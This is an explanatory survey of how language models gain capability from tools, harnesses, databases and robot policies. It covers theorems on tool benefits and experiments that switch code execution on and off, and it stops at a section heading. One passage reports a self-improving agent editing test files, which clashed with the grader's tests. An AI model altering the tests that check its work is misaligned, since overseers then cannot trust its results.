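# Connecting language models to robots, program search and databases: how much capability it adds, and whether that is progress toward general intelligence

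## How a language model is connected to robots, programs and databases

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, which sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. On its own, the model only assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). To produce an answer, software picks one token, adds it to the text so far and runs the model again.

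Engineers can connect a language model to a robot, to a system that writes and runs programs, or to a searchable store of text. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice from early systems that gave a model passages from an outside store, through models that browsed the web or chose actions for a robot, to models that learn from trial and reward when to use a tool. By 2026, language model products ordinarily included such connections. Lambert's *Lecture 11*, from a course on training language models, describes an LLM (large language model) today as "model weights + tools + harness". Researchers disagree about whether these additions are progress toward general intelligence, and the disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what each connection does.

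In this section's example, someone asks a kitchen robot for the milk that expires first. The refrigerator holds three open cartons, and the household keeps a log of when each was opened. The robot looks up the dates, writes a short program to find which carton expires first, and fetches it.

### What the model lacks on its own

The most obvious limitation of a language model on its own is that it cannot act. It can write "pick up the skimmed milk" but cannot pick up the carton. Lambert's example is a request to move and rename a folder of research papers, which a model cannot even attempt with its weights alone.

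A second gap is in parametric knowledge, which is what a model can state from its weights alone. It cannot include the household's milk log, which no developer had, or anything that happened after training ended. Models also fail to recall some facts they learned in training. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage that led up to it, and as known only if the model could also answer four differently worded questions, two of which ran in the reverse direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% without step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly. A lookup can therefore help even when the weights already hold the answer.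 The storage figures would probably be lower for facts from other sources, since developers favor Wikipedia as training material.

Exact long computation is the gap that has changed most. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked leading models from 2025 to add pairs of numbers, with 100 problems at each length from 1 to 100 digits. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, mostly because the models misaligned the two numbers or mishandled a carry. The exception was a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. It usually wrote a short program, and it made mistakes when it skipped the program or miscopied the result.

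Newer models do better. In *LLM Mental Math*, an informal test updated in June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 of their multiplications right, including nine-digit by nine-digit ones. Small models still struggle. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) found in *Close enough?* that the two-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-2B solved only 26.5% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications, though its wrong answers were close, missing by about 1% on average.

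The remaining difficulty for the strongest models is the length of the task. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and errors are independent, its chance of getting *n* dependent steps right is *pⁿ*. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) calculates that a model with 99% accuracy per step would get a 196-step chain right about 14% of the time. Better models can complete longer chains, but they still have a limit. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) measured how many steps of a simple running sum a model could complete in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 completed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. By the same formula, GPT-5's figure implies roughly one error in 10,000 steps. An ordinary computer program runs millions of such steps without error. A current model could date three milk cartons unaided, but it would be much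 less reliable for a whole dairy warehouse.

### The tool-call loop

Most connections to outside software work through tool calls. *What Are Tools Anyway?* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) defines a tool as a function interface to a program that runs outside the language model, where the model generates the call and its arguments. The cycle below is a general form of the one described in *How tool use works*, documentation from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

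1. The surrounding software sends the model the user's request and a list of tools, with the arguments that each one accepts.
2. The model generates text until it has written a structured request, such as the name of a tool and a search term. Generation pauses.
3. An outside program reads the request and carries it out. The model itself never runs anything.
4. The software adds the result to the model's input.
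5. The model continues generating from this longer input. It may write another request, in which case the cycle repeats, or a final answer.

The kitchen robot goes through this loop three times. It first sends a request to the database that holds the milk log, and the database returns three records.

| Carton | Opened | Keeps after opening | Printed date |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, whole milk | 1 December | 5 days | 12 December |
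| B, oat milk | 27 November | 10 days | 20 January |
| C, skimmed milk | 2 December | 5 days | 5 December |

This step, called retrieval, fetches passages or records from an outside store and places them in the model's input. The store may be a database like this one, a collection of documents or the web.

The model's second request contains a program. A carton expires on its printed date or a set number of days after it is opened, whichever comes first.

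```python
from datetime import date, timedelta
cartons = [("A", date(2026, 12, 1), 5, date(2026, 12, 12)),
           ("B", date(2026, 11, 27), 10, date(2027, 1, 20)),
           ("C", date(2026, 12, 2), 5, date(2026, 12, 5))]
def expiry(c):
    return min(c[1] + timedelta(days=c[2]), c[3])
print(min(cartons, key=expiry)[0])
```

A Python interpreter runs the program and returns "C", the carton opened last. Writing such a program is a small case of program synthesis, finding a program that meets a specification. Here the specification is a sentence and one attempt is enough. For harder problems, the specification may be a set of input and output examples, and the model may write thousands of candidate programs. The system then runs them all and keeps those that meet the specification.

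The third request passes an instruction, "fetch the skimmed milk", to the software that moves the arm. The work divides like this:

| Job | Part that does it |
|---|---|
| Interpret the request, choose each next step, write the program | Language model with camera input |
| Supply the dates | Database |
| Calculate the earliest expiry | Python interpreter |
| Reach, grasp and carry | Robot control model |
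| Pass requests and results between the parts | Harness |

The interpreter runs the program exactly, but if the model miscopies a date from the log into the program, the robot will still bring the wrong carton. Pai and Xian observed the same kind of error when a model used exact tools for a long calculation. In every failed run, the tools worked correctly but the model had given one of them a wrong number.

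### The harness

The software around the model is called the harness, or scaffold. It supplies tools and instructions, stores memory and controls repeated attempts. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) proposes four conditions for a harness: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; an interface to tools; management of what enters and leaves the model's input; and at least one control, such as a limit or a check, that does not depend on the model following instructions. The older term "evaluation harness" refers to a program that runs a system through a set of test tasks and scores it afterward, whereas the harness described here acts during the task.

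Such details can decide whether a task succeeds. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the same models in several harnesses. On 63 difficult command-line tasks from the benchmark Terminal-Bench 4, Claude Opus 5 solved 57% in the OpenHands harness and 30% in PI, while GPT-6 Astra solved 49% in OpenHands and 60% in PI. In a separate image-editing task, Kimi K3 issued a command that hung. PI set no time limit on commands, so the model received nothing more and the run expired after 40 minutes. Another harness stopped the command after 300 seconds and reported the timeout, and the model then found its mistake and finished the task.

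Li and colleagues counted one run per task, and the harnesses differed in many settings at once, so we can't tell from the scores which setting mattered. The scores do show that a benchmark measures the model and harness together. That combination can also change without notice. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) points out that a harness update can alter an agent's behavior while the model stays the same.

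### Joining at run time and training in

The tool-call loop connects finished parts while the system is running. It doesn't change the model's weights, so the household could replace its milk log with a different database without retraining the model. The parts usually exchange text, which people can read and check.

The alternative is to train the model itself to handle a new modality (a new kind of input or output). Engineers convert the new data into tokens, or into the numerical form the model uses for tokens, and then adjust the model's weights through training so that it can process them. The most familiar result is a vision-language model, which takes images and text together and answers in text. This lets the kitchen robot tell the skimmed milk from the orange juice.

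A language model can also output robot movements as tokens. In robotics, a policy is the part of the software that turns observations into movements. Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *RT-2*, built one from a vision-language model. They described each movement of a robot arm with eight numbers: three for the hand's change in position, three for its rotation, one for how far the gripper opens and one to signal that the task is over. Each number except the stop signal could take one of 256 values. If sideways movement ranged over 20 centimeters, for instance, each value would cover a little under a millimeter. The model learned to respond to a camera image and an instruction with a string of these numbers, which software converted into motion. A policy of this kind is called a vision-language-action model, or VLA.

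Brohan and colleagues trained the model on robot recordings and web material together, hoping that knowledge from the web would carry over into movement. A tool call cannot combine web knowledge with movement in this way, because the tool and the model share no weights. But the training required demonstrations collected with 13 robots over 17 months, and the model's physical skills were limited to the range shown in them. The largest version, with 55 billion parameters, could issue only one to three commands per second.

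Current robots combine both methods. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system in which a vision-language model plans the steps and tracks progress while a separate VLA produces the movements. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) explains that developers can declare the VLA to the planner as a tool, alongside web search or their own functions. In a demonstration similar to the milk errand, a four-legged Spot robot fetches a popcorn snack on a spoken or written request. The kitchen robot follows this design, with the movements trained in and everything else connected at run time.

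The two methods overlap, because developers also train models to use tools. Anthropic trains Claude on thousands of examples of successful use of certain standard tools, and reports that Claude calls these tools more reliably than custom tools that do the same thing. The skill of calling the tool is then in the model's weights, while the tool remains outside the model. Internalization goes further, in that the model learns to do without a tool what it could previously do only with one.

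### Three questions about a gain

Suppose the kitchen robot used to bring the right carton half the time and brings it nine times in ten after its makers add the log and the interpreter. Whether this counts as an improvement depends on how the makers measure success. A common measure, pass@*k*, is the share of problems that a system solves at least once in *k* attempts. A robot that finds the right carton only once in ten tries scores very well on pass@10, even though it is too unreliable for everyday use.

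An improvement that follows the connection may have another cause, such as a newer model or a better camera installed in the same week. The usual way to check is an ablation, an experiment that removes or changes one component and holds the rest fixed. For the robot, this means disconnecting only the log and measuring how often the robot still succeeds. Pai and Xian ran an ablation on a model that had to compute a cryptographic code through 196 dependent tool calls. When they removed the model's earlier reasoning from its input at each turn, with the same model, prompt and task, success collapsed. Comparisons of whole harnesses need similar care. *MedicalHarness* (2026) holds the tasks, the model and the time limit fixed while it swaps harnesses, then divides the variation in scores among the model, the harness, their interaction, and chance differences between repeated runs.

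The improvement is limited to certain tasks. The log helps with milk but not with a blocked sink. Even a Python interpreter, which is useful for a huge range of problems, has such limits. Wang and colleagues list translation, summarization and sentiment detection among the tasks where tools had brought little benefit by 2024.

Record results from whole systems mainly show whether a system improved, because builders tend to change many things at once. The best evidence about what caused an improvement comes from experiments that switch code execution or a text store on and off, and from comparisons of robot policies with and without web training. Mathematical proofs also provide evidence about cause, by establishing what a model can compute with a given tool but not alone. Other studies try to measure how much of a gain comes from each source, sometimes as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor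 by which training computation would have had to grow to produce the same improvement. Evidence of generality has to come from tasks and surroundings that the builders did not prepare for, such as unfamiliar objects and rooms, or a robot controlled by a model with no robot training. How much breadth would be enough depends on how one defines general intelligence.

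## Proofs of what an external tool adds

Benchmark scores depend on the particular model, harness and tasks, so they cannot show that a model could never do a task without its tool. Since 2025, several research groups have tried to prove such limits. Their proofs concern idealized models and tools, and many of the results depend on how the researchers set up the comparison.

### Guessing an output or fetching it

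*Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (Lin and Xu, 2025) compares a language model that can call an outside program with the same model restricted to text. It starts from a theorem by Wu and colleagues about reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, a common way to train models to reason. Such training can make a correct solution more likely, but it can never find a solution to which the original model gave zero probability. Lin and Xu asked whether a tool removes this limit.

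In their argument, a trajectory consists of the model's text, its tool calls and their results in one attempt at a problem. For a given prompt, a model's *support* is the set of trajectories with a probability above zero. Its *empirical support* is the subset with a probability of at least some threshold ε. If ε is 0.001, the empirical support leaves out any trajectory that would turn up less than once in a thousand attempts on average.

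Only the empirical support is of much use here. A standard language model gives every possible next token a nonzero probability, so its plain support already includes every possible text.

Lin and Xu's first theorem is that, for some threshold ε and some family of problems, the text-only model's empirical support is a strict subset of the tool-equipped model's. It is a subset because the tool-equipped model can leave the tool unused and write whatever the text-only model would have written. The inclusion is strict because, for at least one problem, a correct trajectory passes the threshold only with the tool.

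That problem involves a random oracle, a theoretical black box that answers each new query with a random string of *m* bits and gives the same answer if the query is repeated. It is an idealized version of a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any input into a fixed-length string that looks random. Suppose the task is to report the oracle's output for a certain input. A model can get this output with a tool call. Without the tool, it can only guess, and the guess is right with probability 2⁻ᵐ. If the model succeeds with probability *p* with the tool, it succeeds with probability *p* × 2⁻ᵐ without it.

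For *m* = 20, there are 1,048,576 possible outputs. A model that succeeds 90% of the time with the tool would succeed about once in 1.2 million attempts without it. A threshold of 0.001 easily separates these two success rates. For the 256 bits of SHA-256, the chance of a correct guess is about 10⁻⁷⁷.

The choice of a random oracle guarantees the tool's advantage, because the answer exists only inside the tool and nobody can guess random data. This is a fair description of a private database, such as the kitchen robot's milk log, but a poor one of a Python interpreter. No program computes a true random oracle, so an interpreter would not help with one. A program can compute SHA-256, but that program is public, and a model could in principle work through it in text.

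The other half of the proof also has a weakness, because a model that can leave its tool unused will not always do so. Training that makes tool calls more frequent makes text-only solutions less likely, and the probability of some may fall below ε. The subset relation therefore holds for the best possible use of the tool, but not for every trained model. In their own pass@*k* experiments, Lin and Xu found a few losses alongside much larger gains.

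### Ten million steps in a few dozen tokens

Lin and Xu's second theorem addresses how much text a model would need to do a program's work, if it could do that work in text. They measure a trajectory's length as the total number of tokens in the prompt, the model's text, and the tool's inputs and outputs. A strategy is in the *feasible support* under a budget *B* if the model has some chance of carrying it out within *B* tokens. Two trajectories count as the same strategy if they solve the problem with the same core algorithm.

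Lin and Xu's simplest example is a check on every whole number up to 10 million. In Python, this is a short loop of a few dozen tokens, and raising the limit barely lengthens it. Without code, the model has to write out each check in text. At ten tokens per check, all 10 million would take 100 million tokens. Responses in their experiments were limited to 16,384 tokens, enough for about 1,600 checks.

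Lin and Xu's theorem is that, under a token budget, the feasible support of the text-only model is a strict subset of that of the model with the tool. Their proof fixes the budget and then picks a problem too large for it, which shows that every budget leaves some problems out of the text-only model's reach. As they word it, though, a single problem size works for every budget, which cannot be right because a large enough budget would cover any fixed problem. A budget of a million tokens would allow 100,000 checks, and whether a particular task needs a tool at that budget depends on whether it requires more checks than that.

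In practice, the text-only model would fail because of errors long before it used up its budget. GPT-5's results on running sums imply about one error in 10,000 steps. At that rate, the chance of 10 million correct steps in a row is about 10⁻⁴³⁴. The theorem doesn't account for errors, so in this respect it understates how much tools help.

The argument overstates the case in two other ways. It concerns particular strategies, but a problem may have another solution. A model asked to add up the numbers from 1 to 10 million needs no loop, since the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 gives 50,000,005,000,000 in one line. The comparison can also leave out the work of processing the input. Lin and Xu give the example of a system of 1,000 equations in 1,000 unknowns, which a program solves with one short command. But such a system has a million coefficients. If they are in the prompt, both models must process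 them, so the tool has its full advantage only when the program can read the numbers from a file.

Lin and Xu extend both arguments, informally, to search engines, proof checkers, external memory and robots. A robot's surroundings take the place of the oracle. A model cannot learn what is behind a refrigerator door from any amount of text, but a robot can open the door and look.

Both theorems establish only that a good trajectory exists, not that a model will learn to make the right call. Lin and Xu trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, to use Python on mathematics problems. On problems from AIME 2025, a high school competition, the model wrote its first program after about 4,000 tokens on average, and on one hard problem 4 of 16 responses contained no program. When Lin and Xu adjusted the training to favor early calls, the first program came after about 1,000 tokens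 and the average number of rounds of code rose from 1.3 to 3.3, but accuracy did not measurably change.

### Storing facts or looking them up

The argument for a text store is simpler and concerns how much a model's weights can hold. In *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025) define a fact as a name, an attribute and a value, such as "carton B", "date opened" and "27 November". A model with *P* parameters of *b* bits each has at most 2ᵇᴾ possible settings, and each setting can give only one set of answers. If there are more possible sets of facts than settings, some sets of facts will not fit in any setting of the weights. For one yes-or-no fact about each of ten people, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets, so the weights need at least ten bits.

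In general, a fact with *V* equally possible values takes log₂ *V* bits, and the theorem requires

*P* ≥ (number of facts × average bits per fact) / *b*.

A billion facts, each with about a million possible values, take 20 bits each, or 20 billion bits in total. If every parameter is a 16-bit number, the theorem requires at least 1.25 billion parameters to store them. Real models store less per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li measured about two bits per parameter after thorough training, and at that rate the billion facts need 10 billion parameters. The two-bit rate is measured rather than proved, but it seems hard to raise. According to *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026), running a model's layers several times over, which helps with reasoning, does not increase it.

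Ten billion parameters is far fewer than the 175 billion GPT-3 had in 2020, so the bound does not stop a large model from holding a billion facts. But the model must grow in proportion to the number of facts. The bound also assumes that the facts are unrelated. When Houliston and colleagues made members of the same family share a birthplace, address and occupation, smaller models could store the same number of facts.

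With a database, the size of the model need not depend on the number of facts. Houliston and colleagues prove this by designing a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. It identifies which attribute the question is about, writes the matching start of a database query, copies the name from the question into the query, and copies the returned value into the answer. These steps take at most eight layers. The number of parameters grows with the square of the number of attributes but does not depend on the number of names, so the same model could answer questions about a thousand people or a trillion.

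The facts still take up space in the database, where the 20 billion bits in the example would occupy 2.5 gigabytes. The construction also assumes that the database is correct and that every question follows a fixed template.

In *T1*, Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025) apply similar reasoning to a model that checks whether *a* + *b* = *c* for numbers below *M*. They argue that a nearly perfect checker must memorize an amount of information that grows as *M*³, and that a tool reduces this to zero. They get *M*³ by treating addition as a table of unrelated facts, and zero by assuming that the tool call already gives the right verdict. But a model that has learned to carry needs no table. The models that multiplied nine-digit numbers correctly without tools cannot have memorized nearly 10¹⁸ products. The storage argument is much stronger for facts that follow no rule, such as dates of birth.

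Houliston and colleagues tested their theorems on invented biographies that gave each person's birthplace, birth date, address and occupation. They trained very small models (2,000 to 600,000 parameters) from scratch and looked for the smallest that could recall at least 95% of the facts. Models that memorized the facts needed about eight more parameters for each additional one. Each fact averages 7.8 bits, so these models stored roughly one bit per parameter, half of Allen-Zhu and Li's rate. For models with a database, the required size stopped growing at around 1,000 facts.

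What the database models learned changed at the same threshold. Models trained on fewer than about 1,000 facts memorized their training data despite having the tool, and did worse on new databases than a model that gives the same answer to every question. With more facts, the models learned how to write a query and could use databases they had never seen. The theorem guarantees only that such a model exists, but at least in this setting, ordinary training produced one once the data were varied enough.

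In a second experiment, the group taught up to 50,000 of these facts to existing models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters. Memorizing the facts lowered the models' scores, especially those of small models, on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage. Learning to query a database barely changed the scores and took fewer than 20 training steps, though each answer then took more computation to produce.

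The training itself is a more likely cause of the damage than limited capacity, since it changes weights that the model uses for other things. Houliston and colleagues attribute the damage partly to capacity, but 50,000 facts of 7.8 bits each come to 390,000 bits, which at two bits per parameter is less than 0.2% of the capacity of even the smallest model. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, reached a similar view using another method of writing facts into finished models. With 1,000 to 10,000 facts, they used about 1% of the available capacity, and the training procedure was the limit. Repeating samples of old material during later updates raised retention of the first batch of facts from 19% to 85%, but the HellaSwag score still fell by 13.7 points over six updates that included this repetition. A lookup avoids this damage, which is a practical advantage that the storage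 theorem does not explain.

### Searching with a harness

A model can get around some limits by writing out intermediate steps. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) proves this for chained questions, such as where the mother of a book's author was born. A model that must answer immediately needs extra capacity to combine the facts. If it can first write down the author and then the mother, it needs only as much capacity as it would for a single fact. A model's limits without external tools therefore depend on how much it is allowed to write.

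In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (October 2026), Gai, Block and Risteski asked whether a model can internalize what a harness does for it. Their harness calls a model many times, keeps notes between calls and uses earlier answers to choose the next question. They prove that, if a widely held conjecture about two classes of problems is true, a harness that simulates a search can solve a problem that the model cannot solve in one short answer.

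The first class, TC⁰, contains the yes-or-no problems that a circuit can solve in a fixed number of layers, however long the input. The number of gates can grow polynomially with the input's length, and some gates may test whether most of their inputs are on. A transformer also has a fixed number of layers, and under standard assumptions about numerical precision, everything it can compute in one pass is in TC⁰.

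The second class, NL, contains the yes-or-no problems that a machine can solve with memory that grows only with the logarithm of the input length, if it is allowed lucky guesses. A typical problem is whether a route exists between two points on a map of one-way streets. The machine stores its current position and the number of steps taken, guesses each turn, and answers yes if some series of guesses reaches the destination. If TC⁰ circuits could solve this problem, they could solve every problem in NL. Most complexity theorists believe that they cannot, and therefore that NL is not contained in TC⁰, but nobody has proved it.

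Suppose the task is to determine whether a route exists from one station to another on a map of 1,000 stations, given as a table with one entry for every ordered pair. The harness keeps a list of the stations it has reached and uses the model to check whether a direct connection runs from one station to another. This takes at most a million checks and a few thousand bits of notes. For each check, the model only looks up an entry in the table, which is easier than the hardest tasks in TC⁰. Without the harness, the model has to determine from the whole table whether a route exists.

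Gai and colleagues also let the model write a short chain of reasoning, whose length grows with the logarithm of the input length. This does not help, because there are so few possible chains that a circuit can check them all at once. With two symbols and a length of 2 log₂ *n*, for example, there are only *n*² possible chains. If the conjecture holds, no model of this kind can solve every route problem.

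As with the random oracle, much of the advantage comes from the setup. The harness contains breadth-first search, a textbook algorithm that solves the route problem without a language model. The harness may also make a million calls, while the model gets one short answer. The theorem concerns inputs that grow indefinitely, so it doesn't imply that a given model will fail on a map of 1,000 stations. A model that can write a longer answer may avoid the limit altogether by carrying out the search in its own text.

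Gai and colleagues tested how far this applies to trained models. They recorded the work of a model with a harness (the teacher), then trained a second model (the student) to reproduce those records without the harness. The first tasks were completing strings of nested brackets and solving Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes a box to a target. When teacher and student used the same small network, with 680,000 parameters, the student never matched the teacher. More records, longer training and different mixtures of data made little difference.

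Larger students did better. In Sokoban with A\* search, the gap between student and teacher shrank from 65 percentage points to 13 as the student grew. With backtracking search, the largest students overtook the teacher. A simpler harness was also easier to learn. In the bracket task, one harness only deleted the last four symbols after a mistake and let the model try again. A same-size student reached 97% on familiar material, against the teacher's 99.6%, but the original model already scored 95%. When the mix of bracket types changed, the best student scored 68% and the teacher 87%.

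The pattern recurred on competition mathematics with Qwen3-1.7B. This harness collected 64 independent attempts and merged them in groups of four until one solution remained, using 85 calls in total. It raised accuracy from about 31% to 43.6%. A student of the same size leveled off near 36%, while one with four billion parameters passed the teacher. The larger model probably started with more mathematical knowledge, so this comparison cannot show that greater computing power alone closed the gap.

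An experiment on arithmetic isolates the cause better, because the model's size stayed the same. Each problem took 20 steps, and Gai and colleagues varied how many of them they trained the model to write out. With the harness, which could check each step against the correct one, accuracy stayed high however many steps the model was trained to write. Without the harness, accuracy was far lower when the model was trained to write only a few steps. It jumped between 18 and 19 steps, and from 19 onward it was as high as with the harness.

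## Experiments that switch code execution on and off

Researchers usually measure how much a code interpreter helps real models by giving the same problems to a model that can run programs and to one that cannot. The results depend a good deal on how each model was trained and what the problems require.

### Writing a program instead of an answer

In 2022, two groups proposed having language models answer word problems by writing programs and leaving the calculation to an interpreter. Gao and colleagues called their method PAL, for program-aided language models, and Chen and colleagues called theirs Program of Thoughts. The usual method at the time was chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning and does the arithmetic itself.

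Suppose a dairy receives 48 crates of 24 cartons, discards 37 leaking cartons and packs the rest in boxes of 15. How many boxes can it fill, and how many cartons are left over? A model that reasons in text has to work out that 48 × 24 is 1,152, subtract 37 to get 1,115, and divide by 15. With the newer method, it writes two lines:

```python
cartons = 48 * 24 - 37
print(cartons // 15, cartons % 15)
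```

The interpreter prints 74 and 5. Understanding the problem is still the model's job.

*Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues, 2026) credits these two groups with introducing the approach and cites gains of up to 13.5% on grade school mathematics from work of this kind. Much of the benefit came from avoiding arithmetic errors. The leading models of 2026 rarely make such errors in short calculations, so they have little to gain from running code on these problems, and more recent experiments use much harder ones.

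### Lin and Xu's experiments

Lin and Xu also used competition mathematics to test their theoretical result that a tool widens the range of solutions a model can reach. They trained Qwen3-8B to use Python, by reinforcement learning on 10,000 problems, and compared it with a text-only model. They tested both on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, which have 30 problems each, and on Omni-MATH-512, a set of 512 very difficult problems whose answers a program can check. Each model made 256 attempts at every problem. The table gives the pass@*k* scores, first with Python and then in text only.

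| Benchmark | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 78.3% / 63.3% | 90.2% / 83.1% | 96.7% / 90.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 68.4% / 51.8% | 91.2% / 76.1% | 96.7% / 86.7% |
| Omni-MATH-512 | 51.3% / 35.9% | 72.3% / 55.7% | 82.0% / 68.4% |

The last column matters most for Lin and Xu's argument. Earlier studies had found that reinforcement learning in text makes a model more likely to succeed on its first attempt, but that the original model overtakes it when both have many attempts. The model with Python kept its advantage through all 256 attempts. That advantage was only two problems on AIME 2024 and three on AIME 2025, but Omni-MATH-512 is large enough to be more convincing. Of its problems, 15.4% (about 79) were solved only by the model with Python, and 1.8% (about 9) only by the text-only model.

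However, the text-only model in the pass@*k* test appears to be the original Qwen3-8B, not the text-only version that Lin and Xu trained on the same problems as the model with Python. The two models therefore differ in training as well as in access to Python, and the training probably explains part of the 15-point gap at one attempt. The gap at 256 attempts is harder to explain that way, given the earlier findings about text-only training.

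Lin and Xu tested whether Python helped only with calculation. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro read each Omni-MATH-512 problem with an outline of its solution and rate its "algorithmic friendliness" from 1 to 5. A problem rated 5 is a textbook case for a standard algorithm, one rated 3 can be solved by computation only after a significant mathematical insight, and one rated 1 is too abstract to solve by computation. As expected, Python helped most with problems rated 4 or higher. But even on those rated 2.5 or lower, the model with Python was about 9% ahead of the model without it at 256 attempts.

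One of their examples shows how insight and computation can combine. A polygon has *m* sides of length *a* and *n* sides of a different length *b*, and fits inside a circle of radius *a* + *b* with every corner on the circle. For how many pairs (*m*, *n*), with both numbers at most 100, does such a polygon exist? The model reasoned that the angles at the center of the circle must add up to a full turn, which gave it the equation

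*m* arcsin(*x*/2) + *n* arcsin((1 − *x*)/2) = π, where *x* = *a*/(*a* + *b*).

It then wrote a program that looked for a solution for each of the 10,000 pairs, and the program counted 940.

The answer is correct, but the program does not prove it. The program tests the equation near the ends of two intervals and looks for a change of sign, so it would miss a curve that crosses zero twice within an interval. A proof needs more reasoning but less computation. It would show that the polygon exists exactly when one of the two numbers is below 6 and the other is above 6, which gives 2 × 5 × 94 = 940 pairs. In another example, the model used Python to test particular cases, which supported its guess at the answer before it attempted a proof.

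Python helps with problems whose usual solutions need insight, but these examples suggest that some of the 9% gain may come from making that insight unnecessary. Every problem in the set has an answer that a program can check, so even on an abstract problem, a model may be able to experiment with numbers and guess the result.

### Separating the tool from the training

*Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (Bai, Min and colleagues, 2025) avoids the flaw in Lin and Xu's comparison by testing Qwen2.5-Math-7B with and without code execution, both before and after training it to use Python. Given many attempts, the untrained model solved more problems when simply prompted to write programs than it did in text, and more than the trained version did. Training cannot explain the gain over text, since the weights were the same in both conditions. The training mainly made success more frequent.

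The trained model did much worse when Bai and colleagues took code execution away, and they conclude that it had come to depend on the interpreter. Such dependence can make these experiments overstate how much the tool adds. Suppose a model solves 40% of a set of problems in text. After training with Python, it solves 60% with the tool and 25% without it. Switching the tool off lowers the score by 35 points, but the system has improved by only 20. If the same amount of training in text would have raised the original model to 50%, the tool accounts for only 10 of those 20 points.

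The estimated benefit of a tool can depend heavily on the comparison. In *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) taught a model with 1.5 billion parameters to use Python, first from examples and then by reinforcement learning. Its average on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 48.1% to 56.4%, and the best version with Python reached 58.3%. But DeepScaleR, a model of the same size trained by reinforcement learning in text alone, scored 56.3%. The training data differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that Python itself contributed far less than the 8-point gain.

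The clearer benefit in that study was efficiency. Models that had learned to reason in text tended to work through a calculation in text before running any code, then check the interpreter's result the same way. Li, Tang and colleagues wrote 30 examples that interrupted these habits with hints, such as a reminder that Python's arithmetic needs no checking. Models trained this way used about 30% fewer tokens at 32 billion parameters and 50% fewer at 1.5 billion.

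Bai and colleagues found an even larger reduction in tokens. Their model, which could run Python, averaged 34.4% on three hard benchmarks with about 1,700 tokens per answer. Qwen3-8B, which reasoned only in text and had a limit of 10,000 tokens, scored 33.0% with about 9,700. Another text-only model reached 44.7% but used 13,800. On these problems, a model could make up for the lack of an interpreter by writing much more.

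Results also depend on how well a model uses the interpreter. Payoungkhamdee and colleagues observed that the better models more often checked intermediate results, revised failed attempts and worked backward from the goal. Training on examples of this behavior improved two of three models, but the third, Qwen3-8B, did worse with it than with ordinary training.

### When code does not help

The gain from Python also depends on the kind of problem. Bai and colleagues found large gains in algebra, number theory and combinatorics, but very little in geometry, even after training. Solving a geometry problem often requires finding the right construction, and precise calculation doesn't help if the construction is wrong.

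A program that runs without errors can also mislead the model. In 36% of the wrong answers that Bai and colleagues examined, every program had run successfully. They suggest that the model tends to stop looking for mistakes once it gets a plausible output, whereas an error message forces it to reconsider. Of the correct answers, 39% included at least one program that had failed. These figures do not show that the successful programs caused the wrong answers, since the model might have failed on those problems anyway.

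*From Proof to Program* (2025) describes a related problem, which it calls "Tool-Induced Myopia". With a code interpreter, models' final-answer accuracy rose by up to 19.3 percentage points, but their reasoning became shallower, and it became less coherent the more often they called the tool. In the polygon example, too, the count was correct but there was no proof. The version with the tool could be worse for a mathematician who wants to know why the answer is true, but a benchmark that checks only final answers would still record an improvement.

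An average can also hide how a tool helps. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) examined six models that could call tools while reasoning about images. Often a model called a tool and then made no real use of the result. Most of the overall gain came from the minority of cases in which models called the tool sensibly and used the result.

An extra tool may even make a system worse. In *One Recipe, Many Harnesses*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a model review its failed attempts at repairing software, then edit its own harness, meaning its instructions, memory and tools. The model almost never added a tool, so the group installed one in advance, a program that finds duplicated code, to test whether it would help. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 11.1% of the test problems with the starting harness. After three rounds of self-improvement, it solved 22.2% without the extra tool and 9.3% with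 it.

Yang and colleagues explain that using the tool took up some of the model's limited steps, and that the model spent its editing rounds fitting the tool in instead of writing useful rules. Such rules brought most of the improvement in their main experiments. The most valuable rule was to leave test files alone, because the model's edits to them conflicted with the grader's tests and caused correct repairs to fail.

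The result is only suggestive, because the group ran each setting once and the standard deviations of such improvements elsewhere in the study were between 4 and 10 points. The details are also unclear, since the paper describes this as a test on C++ problems, but its main C++ results for the same model rise from 12.9% to 87.1%. The model could run shell commands in both conditions, so the experiment tests the value of one more tool and is not evidence against code execution itself.

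### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

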